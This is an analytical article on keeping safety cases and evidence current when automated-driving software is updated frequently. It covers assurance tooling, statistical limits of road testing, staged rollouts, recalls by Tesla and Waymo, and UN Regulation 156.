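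The Evidential Tool Bus (ETB) connects testing and analysis tools and keeps track of what they produce. The team first drew a pattern for the argument as a tree of goals, then translated it into Datalog, a simple logic language. A Datalog rule states that a goal holds if all the goals it depends on hold. The top rule amounts to

safe parking system ← valid requirements AND safe components AND safe overall system

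Each goal in a rule also lists its inputs, such as the requirements or the training data, and its outputs, such as a test report. ETB works down through the rules, starts a tool wherever a goal needs evidence, and returns either a complete set of claims or the step that failed. Companies can run their own copies of ETB, so a supplier can contribute evidence from tools on its own computers.

When an input changes, ETB uses the same rules to decide what to repeat. If engineers edit the requirements, it always repeats the goals that use the requirements directly, such as checking them and translating them into a formal specification. Other goals, such as the safety of the planner, use only the formal specification, so ETB repeats them only if the specification has changed. If an engineer only corrects a spelling mistake, the specification should stay the same and the planner's evidence remains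 valid.

The paper's worked example lists five goals that a change in the requirements affects indirectly. It seems to miss some, such as the goal for testing the whole system in simulation, which also uses the formal specification according to the printed rules. The example may simply be incomplete, but the same gap in a real list would leave the most important tests out of date.

Sorokin and colleagues connected only one tool, OpenSBT, which searches in simulation for situations where the parking system behaves dangerously. In the demonstration, it found such situations, and ETB stored them as evidence for the testing goal. The printed code registers the claim as soon as OpenSBT has run, whatever it finds. The claim therefore shows that somebody tested the system, and a person or a further rule still has to decide whether the results are acceptable. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that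 they did not establish whether individual claims are valid, for example whether further failures exist. They also had to write and check the rules by hand, which they found manageable for simple cases. They give no figures for time saved, errors or missed dependencies, so the study shows that the mechanism runs but not that it takes less work or is more reliable than manual upkeep.

In *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues used a later version of ETB to add doubts to a safety case automatically. They simulated a code change that added a software library with a known security vulnerability. ETB detected the changed file and reran two analyses, one of which found that a security property no longer held. Another tool then wrote a defeater, an explicit reason for doubt, and attached it to the affected claim. This does more than replace stale evidence,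 but it worked because an existing analysis could detect the problem. As far as anyone has reported, no such analysis existed for how a Jeep's hybrid controller reacted to incomplete messages.

### Wayve and the 150 subcases

Varadarajan and colleagues built their tools for Assurance 2.0, a version of the claims-argument-evidence notation that provides reusable pieces of argument and requires developers to look for defeaters and either refute them or justify accepting them. Assurance 2.0 has no standard way of dividing up a large safety case, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. The paper applies it to Wayve's AV2.0, in which a single neural network learns the whole driving task from data. One author is a safety engineer at Wayve.

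Their method divides the vehicle's life into 15 stages: five for requirements, six for testing and four after the vehicle goes into service. For each stage, the safety case has to cover people, tools, materials, methods and the working environment. Each of these five topics needs one argument that it is appropriate and another that somebody has checked the evidence. The minimum is therefore

15 × 5 × 2 = 150 subcases

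before anybody adds a defeater. If an engineer needed 15 minutes to look at each subcase, one pass would take 37.5 hours, about a working week. With weekly releases, that would occupy one person permanently, so engineers need a reliable way to tell which subcases an update leaves alone.

The published case study covers three parts of the safety case: materials for the requirements stages, people for the testing stages and methods for the stages after release. For people, the evidence is CVs and reports comparing them with the qualifications each role needs. For updates, it includes a documented method for revising the safety case and an audit report on that method. An auditor can confirm from this evidence that Wayve has a procedure, but not that Wayve followed it for a given release or that the new network drives safely. The paper doesn't follow the safety case through an actual update.

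Chen and colleagues recorded the case in 15 spreadsheets because a diagram of this size is hard to draw by hand. They leave the software for turning the spreadsheets into diagrams to future work, so no measurements yet support their conclusion that the method reduces manual effort. They also concede that their criteria are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence.

One of the published tables contains a small mistake. In the row for test execution, the claim is that the people responsible for setting up the test environment are suitable, but the evidence is about the test engineers who run the tests. A careful reader would notice that the claim is about the wrong job, but a program that checks whether every claim has evidence would accept the row.

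### What developers report

Nouri, Berger and Törner (2022), in *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment*, interviewed eight practitioners about frequent updates to automated driving, including a solution architect, a product owner, a verification engineer and a function developer. They said impact analysis is so slow that companies tend to collect several changes and analyse them together. If an analysis takes three weeks regardless of size, analysing ten changes one after another takes 30 weeks, while analysing them as a batch takes three. But a change that is ready early has to wait for the others, so the developers learn later how it performs on the road.

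A hazard analysis takes several weeks to months in practice, and even a slight change to a function's speed range can require revising it. Safety arguments are hard to keep up to date because people often write them as ordinary prose and store the evidence in many separate tools. Security changes can also conflict with safety requirements, so one team's solution may require another team to redo its work.

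The study sorts these problems into nine groups but doesn't report how many interviewees mentioned each one. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own contacts and showed them a list of general challenges to comment on, so agreement is less informative than unprompted complaints would have been. None of the eight had the job title of independent assessor. The study is good evidence that these problems exist in some companies, but it can't show how common they are or how assessors experience them.

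The 2025 literature review, which also has authors from Volvo Cars, sorts the problems into 11 groups and matches them with proposed solutions. It cites an estimate by Munk and Schweizer that updating a safety case may take up to two weeks for a single bug fix, and longer for a new feature. The review lists 319 extracted studies as its basis but cites only about 110 sources, including standards and company reports, so 319 is probably the number of papers before the final selection. Nouri and colleagues found no source that disputed a problem or solution described in another. This may be because few people have tested the solutions, rather than because the sources agree. They call for more research into how well the solutions work.

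They also read the safety reports that 28 developers of automated vehicles had published through the US regulator. The companies wrote mostly about testing and said little about requirements or safety analysis. AutoX reported that efficient test tools allowed it to update its software within two days. If the safety case for one bug fix takes two weeks, it delays the release more than testing does.

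### What a tool can check and what needs judgement

Cârlan and colleagues propose that tools do most of the work. Engineers would store the safety case with the code, so that the effort of updating it depends on the size of the change rather than the size of the whole vehicle system. Manual reviews would only complement automated checks, and assessors would query the live safety case instead of reading documents. The paper presents principles but no measurements, and one author's company is developing a commercial platform based on those principles. Even so, a program can compare thousands of version numbers after every change, which people do badly.

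Assurance 2.0 separates an argument's validity from its soundness. A tool can check validity by confirming that the argument is connected, has one main claim, and ends every branch in evidence or an assumption. Soundness also requires each piece of evidence and each step of reasoning to be true. If an engineer changes "50 km/h" to "60 km/h" in an argument about braking without updating the stopping distance, the argument is still valid but no longer sound. A tool could catch this error if the engineers had written the stopping distance as a formula that it can recalculate, but many other steps, such as the claim that a set of test roads is varied enough, have no formula.

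The same applies to the strength of evidence. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest measuring how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite:

weight = log (P(E | C) / P(E | not C))

Here P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The Volvo brake fault, for example, appeared only after a long downhill coast, so a faulty car passes an ordinary brake test as easily as a healthy one. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the test has no weight against this fault. If a healthy car passed a test with a long coast 99.9% of the time and a faulty car passed it 1% of the time, the ratio would be about 100 and the weight, using base 10 logarithms, would be 2. A tool would mark both test results as current. Somebody has to estimate the probabilities, which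 requires thinking of the fault first.

Tools can also contain errors. Sorokin and colleagues' printed code for connecting OpenSBT reads the specification and the permitted operating conditions from the same input, although the rules supply them separately. This may be a slip in the printed example, but in a real system it could make every later test run under the wrong conditions. ISO 26262 therefore requires evidence that engineers can trust their safety tools. According to the literature review, a tool may need extensive validation if its errors could affect a safety requirement without anyone noticing, and engineers must check the output of automated impact analysis, which reduces the time it saves.

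Language models may take over part of this judgement. The review cites a study in which GPT-4 wrote safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation. The evaluators gave it an A but still recommended human review. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are far more capable, so the study is weak evidence of what they can do. But if a manufacturer uses the same model to write an argument and to review it, the model may miss the same hazard both times.

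Human review is limited by the assessor's time. If an independent assessor needs three working days for each release, monthly releases take 36 days a year and weekly releases take 156. An assessor with four customers that release weekly would need 624 working days a year. The assessor would probably spend less time on each release, and the records would not show this.

### Are small changes easier to judge?

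Supporters of frequent releases can argue that a reviewer understands one small change better than a yearly package of fifty. Suppose developers make 20 changes, any two of which might interfere with each other. If they release all 20 together, the reviewer has to consider 190 pairs at once. Releasing them one at a time doesn't reduce the total, because each new change can still interfere with all the earlier ones. But the reviewer considers at most 19 new pairs at a time, and the earlier changes have already been used on the road. If a fault appears, engineers usually have one likely cause to investigate instead of 20.

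The Volvo recall supports this view, because the faulty brake change was released with a camera fix. If it had been released alone, reviewers would have given it their full attention and been more likely to ask for brake tests. The Jeep recall is evidence against it, since that update was apparently narrow. Small changes are easier to review only if the reviewer can tell what they affect, so frequent releases depend on good impact analysis even more than rare ones do.

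The argument also assumes that smaller changes take less time to review. At the companies in the interview study, impact analysis takes so much work that people try not to do it often. Until it takes less work, splitting a release into 20 parts will mainly create 20 slow reviews.

### When acceptable changes add up

Reviewers who compare each release only with the one before can miss a slow decline. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 5% of pedestrians, and each monthly release raises that rate by 0.2 percentage points. If the engineers test each release on a fresh set of 10,000 images, chance alone often produces a difference of that size, so they have no reason to reject any single release. After 11 releases, the detector misses 7.2% and exceeds the 7% limit that the SMIRK team set for its detector. Checking against a fixed limit reveals the decline at that point, and comparing with the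 original version could reveal it earlier.

According to the literature review, Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, tests its latest build against its stable version each week and adopts the new build only if it shows significant safety improvements. This rule is stricter than "no worse than before" and makes a decline in overall safety unlikely. A rare hazard can still get worse from one version to the next if common ones improve by more, so each hazard needs its own limit.

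Doubts about the argument accumulate as well. Varadarajan and colleagues estimate the doubt about a claim by adding up the doubts about everything that supports it:

doubt about the main claim = sum of the doubts about its supporting claims

In the braking example, suppose the doubt is 1% for detection, 1% for braking and 0.5% for the reasoning that connects them, which gives the main claim a doubt of 2.5%. If each release adds 0.2 percentage points, perhaps because the engineers repeat only some of the detector tests, the doubt passes a limit of 4% at the eighth release, even though each reviewer accepted only a very small addition. The percentages are personal estimates, so the total is no more accurate than they are, and it leaves out any hazard that nobody has thought of. It is mainly useful for showing the reviewer of the eighth release that the previous seven releases have used up most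 of the allowance.

Skipped tests cause a similar problem. An engineer may reasonably decide that a small change doesn't justify repeating a week of brake tests in hot weather. If engineers make that decision for ten releases in a row, the latest hot-weather results describe software that is ten versions old. Each time, they have compared the new release only with the one before it, so their written reasons don't cover the combined changes. The written reason for skipping a test should therefore compare the new release with the last version tested, and should expire after a set number of releases.

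Manufacturers can also schedule a full review, for instance after every tenth release, in which assessors treat the car as a new product. With weekly releases, this means about five full reviews a year instead of 52. The assessors would consider all the accepted doubts and exceptions together, because whoever approved each one knew only about the earlier ones.

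## What driving data can show about a new version

Even a full review covers only the hazards that somebody has thought of. Cars on the road encounter others, so manufacturers also use driving data as evidence that a release is safe. But each new version starts with no mileage, and the next release may replace it before it has accumulated much.

### How far a version has to drive

Suppose the software causes collisions at a constant average rate of r per kilometre, and each collision is independent of the others. The probability of driving n kilometres without one is then

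P(no collisions) = e^(−rn)

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the fleet has to drive so far without a collision that software with rate r would manage it only 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day covers 200,000 km a day.

| Rate to rule out | Distance without a collision | Time for 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
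| 1 per 100,000 km | 300,000 km | 1.5 days |
| 1 per million km | 3 million km | 15 days |
| 1 per 10 million km | 30 million km | 150 days |
| 1 per 100 million km | 300 million km | 1,500 days |

Testing the rate in the last row takes more than four years, and fatal crashes on US roads are roughly that rare. With weekly releases, the fleet drives 1.4 million km on each version, so a week without a collision shows only that collisions happen less than once per 470,000 km. The manufacturer would need 50,000 cars to rule out, within a month, a rate of one collision per 100 million km.

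Testing can continue after a single collision, but the required distance rises from 3/r to about 4.7/r, or from 15 days to 24 in the second row. The test driving also has to resemble future driving. Volvo's brake fault required a long downhill coast, so millions of kilometres in a flat city would not have revealed it.

### How much the old version's record counts

If version 7 has driven 300 million km safely and version 8 differs only by a small fix, starting again from zero seems wasteful. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much credit the new system can take from the old one. They had in mind protection systems such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, which act only when something demands it. For a car, a demand could be each encounter with a stopped school bus. The analysis assumes that:

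- the new system does the same job as the old one in the same environment
- the tests represent real use and are independent of each other
- the new system has passed n tests without failing
- the assessor can state a probability c that the new system is no worse than the old one

The assessor doesn't have to describe the new system any further. The method uses the set of beliefs that gives the highest expected failure probability among all those compatible with these statements.

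In the simplest case, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the cautious estimate is that the new system fails in 11% of demands. This falls to 0.104% after 1,000 tests without a failure, and to 0.1% after 10,000. Further tests cannot lower it below 0.1%, because the assessor never claimed that the old system was better than that.

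The limit drops if the old system's record supports a more detailed description. In a second example, the old system's failure probability has a distribution that averages about 1,000 failures per million demands. The table shows the new system's expected failures per million demands. The "shortcut" column uses the old system's distribution as the starting point for the new system and applies the standard Bayesian calculation.

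| Tests without a failure | Shortcut | Certain that the new system is no worse | 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 | 645 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 | 237 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 | 114 |

The shortcut can be too optimistic, although it gives an improved system no credit for the improvement. After 100,000 tests, its estimate is about a third of the cautious one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old. A very bad system soon fails a test. The shortcut ignores the possibility that an update makes such a system somewhat better, so that it passes all the tests but is still much worse than the assessor hopes.

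Even a little doubt that the new version is an improvement raises the estimated failure rate. After 100,000 tests, the estimate is 26 failures per million if the improvement is certain, but 114 at 90% belief, and further testing can never bring the latter below 86. At 99% belief, with a nearly identical starting distribution, the estimate is 39 and the limit is 10. Littlewood and colleagues compare this cautious method with a calculation that ignores the old system and uses a 99% confidence level. That calculation requires about 175,000 tests to support a claim of 26 failures per million, and about 40,000 to support 114. The cautious method therefore requires far fewer tests when the improvement is certain, but more than twice as many at 90% belief.

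Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anybody had put a number on c, the confidence that a new version is no worse than the old one. A manufacturer with frequent releases could estimate it from its own history. If it found that four of its last 100 releases had made some hazard worse, it couldn't claim certainty about the next one, and it may have missed others. They also warn that a new component can be more reliable by its own specification and still make the whole system less reliable, if the specification misdescribes what the system needs.

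The same mathematics applies when the software stays the same and the environment changes, if the new environment is probably no harder than the old one. Robotaxi companies assume this, at least implicitly, when they count experience in one city as evidence for another. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo's cars keep encountering unexpected situations as the company expands to 15 US cities.

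### Shadow mode

A manufacturer can build up some of the test mileage before the new version controls anything. In shadow mode, the new software runs in the car on live sensor data and calculates what it would do, while the old software or a human driver stays in control. Engineers then study the moments when the new software would have acted differently. Its mistakes put nobody at risk, unless the extra load on the car's computers causes a problem.

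Shadow mode works well for perception. If the new detector misses a cyclist that the old one found, the record shows the miss. Shadow mode works less well for driving decisions, because the new software's choices don't affect what happens next.

Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h when an obstacle appears 50 metres ahead. The active version brakes at once at 5 m/s² and stops after 40 metres. The shadow version reacts one second later. By then the car has already slowed to 54 km/h, is 32.5 metres from the obstacle and needs only 22.5 metres to stop. In the record, the shadow version looks a little slow but safe. If the shadow version had been in control, the car would have travelled 20 metres at 72 km/h before braking and hit the obstacle at 36 km/h.

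Other people also react to what the car actually does. A pedestrian who sees the car slow down may start to cross, which would not have happened with a version that kept its speed. Engineers can restart the scene in simulation from the moment the two versions disagree and let the new version drive, but the result depends on how closely the simulated pedestrian behaves like a real one.

### Releasing in stages

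The next step is to give the new version control of a few cars, then more. Suppose the old version has one minor collision per million km. The manufacturer wants a rule that stops the release if the new version is worse, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting an increase of a given size. The table shows how far 1,000 cars have to drive, measured by the number of minor collisions the old version would have had over the same distance.

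| Increase to detect | Events expected from the old version | Time at 1 event per million km | Time at 1 event per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 9 | 45 days | 11 hours |
| 50% more | 31 | 155 days | 1.5 days |
| 10% more | 650 | 9 years | 1 month |

To detect a doubling of the event rate, the rule is to stop if the fifteenth event occurs within 9 million km. Engineers can check the count every day without causing extra false alarms, since the count never goes down. If the new version is ten times as bad as the old one, the fifteenth event occurs after about 1.5 million km, or about a week of driving.

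Fifteen collisions is a lot of harm to accept for a statistical result, so the rule is better suited to frequent, minor events. A manufacturer can stop after the first severe event and investigate.

A smaller group reduces the harm done after the fifteenth event, while people notice the problem, discuss it and withdraw the software. Until then, group size affects how long the events take to accumulate but not how many there are. If withdrawing the software takes five days from the fifteenth event and the new version is ten times as bad, 1,000 cars have another ten collisions and 100 cars have one. However, a week without a failure in 100 cars rules out only faults that occur more than about once per 47,000 km.

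Early users may also differ from other owners. If a fault appears only in city driving, once per 10,000 km, and early users do 10% of their driving in cities while other owners do 60%, the other owners will encounter it six times as often per kilometre. Volunteers may also watch the car more closely than most owners and take over sooner, preventing collisions that would otherwise have appeared in the data.

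Choosing the cars at random within each city and model avoids most of this bias. A robotaxi company can do this easily, whereas a company that sells cars depends on who accepts the update. Leaving a second random group on the old version during the same weeks also helps, because weather and traffic then affect both groups equally. Each group then has to drive about twice the distance in the table, because the old version's rate must also be estimated.

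### Tesla's version 10.3

In October 2021, Tesla withdrew version 10.3 of its "Full-Self Driving" software within a day. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes the sequence of events, and FenderBender's *Tesla Recalls 12K Units Over Software Error* identifies the version.

- Saturday 23 October, late: Tesla released the software to owners in a limited early-access programme.
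- Sunday morning: owners began reporting false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On the others it switched off the two functions, restored an earlier version, or did both.
- Sunday evening: engineers had reproduced the fault, found its cause and written a correction, which they tested overnight.
- Monday morning: Tesla began sending out the corrected version and switched the functions back on.
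- Tuesday: Tesla decided to recall the software.

The fault occurred when a car woke from a standby mode in which one of two chips had been asleep. The chips stopped communicating, the camera software ran irregularly, and the car miscalculated other vehicles' speeds. A test that always started with a fully awake car would have missed the fault.

The recall covered 11,728 cars, and Tesla received 39 reports that were or might have been related, or about one per 300 cars. There were no known crashes. At the same rate, a first group of 100 cars would have had a 72% chance of producing no reports, while a group of 1,000 would have produced about three. Tesla could therefore probably have found the fault with a tenth of the cars.

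The overnight tests showed that the corrected software no longer produced this fault, but they were too short to show much about other faults. The quick response also left some cars driving without automatic emergency braking until the correction arrived.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo owns its cars and can examine their recordings, so it should find faults sooner than a company that relies on customers' reports. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no known trouble with school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that release, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car could drive on while the red lights were still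 flashing.

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. Its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and in October its engineers traced the cause while analysing a rise in such events. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

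People outside the company were also finding cases. Good Morning America reported that cameras on Austin's school buses had recorded at least 19 incidents since the school year began in August. The city's school district wrote that five of them happened after Waymo reassured it about software updates in a letter of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the five may involve cars that had not yet received the fix.

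At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked remote assistance whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. An earlier recall had changed how the car weighed blocking a bus against staying put, but this failure had a different cause. To judge whether a fix worked, engineers have to count only the failures it was meant to prevent, but children's safety depends on all failures, whatever their cause.

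In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It said most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The article lists only Austin's 19 cases and six in Atlanta. Austin had reported its 19 by early December 2025, so NHTSA presumably also counts later cases.

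Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, because the 12 earlier citations came within seven weeks. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if somebody saw or filmed it. It would be more useful to know how many stopped school buses the cars met. If they met 30,000 without driving past one, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 10,000.

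### Floods and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the company used operational controls and map changes that same day to limit where and in what weather its cars could drive while it worked on a final remedy. The recall covered 3,791 cars. These limits concerned faster roads, and in November several cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco.

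Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one entry into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, five more on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of planned closures. The Bay Area events still happened, partly for a different reason: the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards and drove between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June.

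On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California barred the company from its freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite corrective actions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026), covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One concerns cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals, a problem Waymo had already corrected. The other concerns cars entering closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale,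 2026) counts 11 such entries and reports that the cars are staying off freeways until Waymo has a final fix.

| Problem | Evidence that revealed it | First response | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on beside a stopped school bus | Waymo's monitoring and cameras on buses | New software, 5 to 17 November 2025 | More cases, at least one with a different cause |
| Flooded faster roads | One car | Limits on the same day | Cars stuck on flooded city streets |
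| Freeway construction zones | 13 entries on three days | Limits, then new software in June 2026 | Three cars in a closure on 5 November |

The events of 5 November show that the June software did not remove the hazard, but not whether it reduced it. Finding out would require Waymo to publish how many closures its cars met before and after the update. Raw incident counts can't be compared directly because the number of cars in the recalls grew by 46% between December 2025 and November 2026. With the same failure rate and the same driving per car, incidents would also grow by 46%.

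The 13 entries also show why every kilometre shouldn't be treated as an independent test. All the cars run the same software, so a closure that confuses one is likely to confuse the next. Thirteen entries on three days are therefore closer to three independent failures than to 13. Likewise, 1,000 cars that pass one well-marked closure without trouble provide much less evidence than cars that pass 1,000 different closures. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors needn't assume independence and can include their doubt about it in a cautious estimate.

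### Near misses

The school-bus cases that Waymo linked to its fault revealed it within days of the broad deployment, and none ended in a collision. Safety engineers call such events leading measures because they tend to appear before anybody gets hurt. Other leading measures include hard braking, very small gaps to other road users and unusual numbers of requests for remote help. Crash totals react much more slowly. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, its safety chief said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure can be correct despite the fault, because a new fault near school buses, like the Wuhan outage, hardly changes a long-run average.

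A leading measure, such as near misses, is useful only while its link to harm stays the same, and an update can change that link. Suppose the old version has one collision for every 1,000 near misses. The new version halves the near misses but has one collision for every 300 of them. Judged by near misses alone, the new version would look much safer, even though collisions have risen by two-thirds.

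Hard-braking data is particularly easy to misread. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't brake for them, so the worst mistakes may not appear in the braking record. Engineers can reduce this problem by running a slower, more accurate detector over the recordings afterwards and measuring how close the car came to people. Independent cameras are even better, such as those on Austin's buses, which filmed every car that drove past regardless of what its software had detected.

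### Who carries the risk

Except for shadow mode, all of this evidence comes from letting new software drive among people who never agreed to test it. Tesla's early-access owners had volunteered, but the drivers behind them had not, and they could have hit a car that braked for no reason. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were getting on and off buses. The incident at 7:55 on 12 January shows that at least one Waymo car was still on the road at such a time.

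Manufacturers can answer that waiting is dangerous too. Suppose a known fault injures two people a month across a fleet. An update fixes it but has a 10% chance of introducing a new fault that would injure ten people a month and take two weeks to find and remove. Releasing the update to everyone today would cause an expected 0.5 injuries from the new fault. Testing it for another month would allow two injuries from the old one, even if the tests catch everything.

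Staged release has a drawback here too, because some cars wait longer for the fix. If only a tenth of the cars receive the update in the first two weeks, the rest are expected to cause 0.9 injuries in that time. Waymo's school-bus fix took 12 days to reach the whole fleet, and the last citation that the company linked to the fault came on the tenth day. An urgent fix therefore justifies larger and faster stages than an ordinary release.

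This argument applies only when the update fixes a known fault. If the update adds a convenience feature, waiting another month injures nobody, and releasing it earlier would put other road users at risk just so that owners or passengers could have the feature sooner. A manufacturer that combines a fix with new features in one release cannot separate the two cases, and should not use the urgency of the fix to justify testing the new features less.

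Often the company can also keep the car out of the dangerous situation while it tests the fix. Waymo did this with flooded roads and freeways. In its account of the school-bus recall, Waymo mentions no such limit during the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the rollout. Such limits mean fewer rides, and if robotaxis are safer than human drivers, some passengers will travel less safely without them. A company that sells cars has fewer options, because it can't tell owners where to drive. It can switch a function off remotely, as Tesla did, but drivers then lose whatever protection the function gave them.

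## What regulators ask for when software or services change

A manufacturer may need permission to release an update, even if it has good evidence that the update is safe to release. In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority approves each vehicle type before it goes on sale, and a later software change can require the authority to review that approval. US manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator intervenes when a car turns out to be defective.

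### A lane-change feature under UN Regulation 156

Suppose a car can already keep its lane and its distance on motorways while the driver watches the road. Its manufacturer wants to add automatic lane changes through an over-the-air update. The car may change lanes by itself only on roads in a list that the manufacturer keeps on a server.

UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, publishes the two most relevant regulations. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that assist a driver with steering and speed, and *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates. Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for planning, checking and recording updates. The certificate is valid for at most three years. The manufacturer must then document nine points for every update. The entries below are invented.

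| Point to document | Entry for the lane-change update |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Add automatic lane changes on listed motorways |
| Systems the update may affect | Steering, indicators, rear radar, driver monitoring |
| Which of these have type approval | Steering, indicators and the driver assistance system |
| Whether they still meet their requirements | Driver assistance needs new tests; the others are unaffected |
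| Whether any approved parameter changes | Yes, the approved description includes no lane changes |
| Whether the manufacturer sought approval | Yes, for the driver assistance system |
| How and when the car may install it | Parked, with enough battery charge |
| Confirmation that installation is safe and secure | Signed by the update team |
| Confirmation that the software passed its tests | Signed by the test team, with report numbers |

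In the last entry, the manufacturer confirms that the software passed its tests, but Regulation 156 leaves the choice of tests to the manufacturer and to the regulation for each system. If a manufacturer's brake tests never include a long downhill coast, it could truthfully sign that entry for software with Volvo's brake fault.

Whether the update affects an existing approval depends on whether the manufacturer has to change the documents it submitted for approval, whether the old test results no longer cover the car, and whether a changed function affects the approval. All three are true for automatic lane changes. The manufacturer has to notify the authority that approved the driver assistance system, and the authority can ask for more tests before it extends the approval. If the change is large enough to create a different vehicle type, the manufacturer needs a new approval.

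The manufacturer may answer no to all three questions for an update that only makes lane keeping smoother. It then records its reasons and releases the update without seeking approval. Because the manufacturer answers the questions itself, an authority may learn of a wrong "no" only in an audit or after an accident. The impact analysis behind the answers therefore matters more than the form.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, from a website that summarises the working papers behind UN vehicle rules, describes the RXSWIN as "a dedicated identifier, defined by the vehicle manufacturer". It identifies all the software that matters to one approval, and the X stands for the regulation number. The RXSWIN has to change when an update leads to an extension or a new approval. It can stay the same after a smaller fix, so two cars with the same RXSWIN may run different code. An inspector can tell from the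 RXSWIN which approval applies, but needs the manufacturer's register of versions and hashes to find out exactly which software the car should have.

Before installation, the manufacturer must tell the owner what the update is for, what it changes, how long it takes, which functions will be unavailable and how to install it safely. If installing the update during a journey could be dangerous, the car must prevent driving until installation has finished. Afterwards, the owner must be able to find out whether the update succeeded and how the manual has changed. For automatic lane changes, this information is part of the safety argument, because a driver who doesn't know about the feature may resist the steering wheel's movement.

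### The 01 series of amendments

Type approval traditionally concerns a car at the time of sale, whereas updates change cars that people already own. The 01 series, a revised version of Regulation 156, deals with this more directly, but experts still disagree about how to read it. According to a question paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it requires an RXSWIN for every approval that the manufacturer assesses during an update to a registered car, except for systems that the manufacturer doesn't plan to update. On this reading, the lane-change car needs separate RXSWINs for steering, indicators and driver assistance.

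The original regulation lets a manufacturer omit RXSWINs from the car if it declares the software versions to the authority and updates the declaration whenever the versions change. The same paper proposes dropping the repeated declarations, on the grounds that manufacturers now declare the versions under each regulation anyway.

The 01 series may also force manufacturers to change their procedures. The declaration and certificate for the management system will therefore state which series they apply to, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025).

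Other regulations need matching changes. A French proposal from April 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs lists, would let manufacturers obtain separate approvals for the software in new cars and in registered ones, and extend an approval for registered cars after production has ended. Without such a rule, a manufacturer could stop building a car but still have to update it for ten years under an approval it can no longer extend. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* describes a later paper that would remove a proposed link between Regulation 171 and the 01 series. If the drafters accept this change, approval under Regulation 171 will not by itself oblige the manufacturer to follow the new series.

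Governments also disagree about who should certify the procedures. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the management system and another had approved the car, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. It proposed that a single authority do both. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers' and suppliers' associations replied in September 2026 that a company with approvals in several countries would then need two or three certificates for the same procedures. Germany's proposal would let one assessor see the whole history of a car's updates, which is valuable when small changes add up.

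### Update servers and attacks on them

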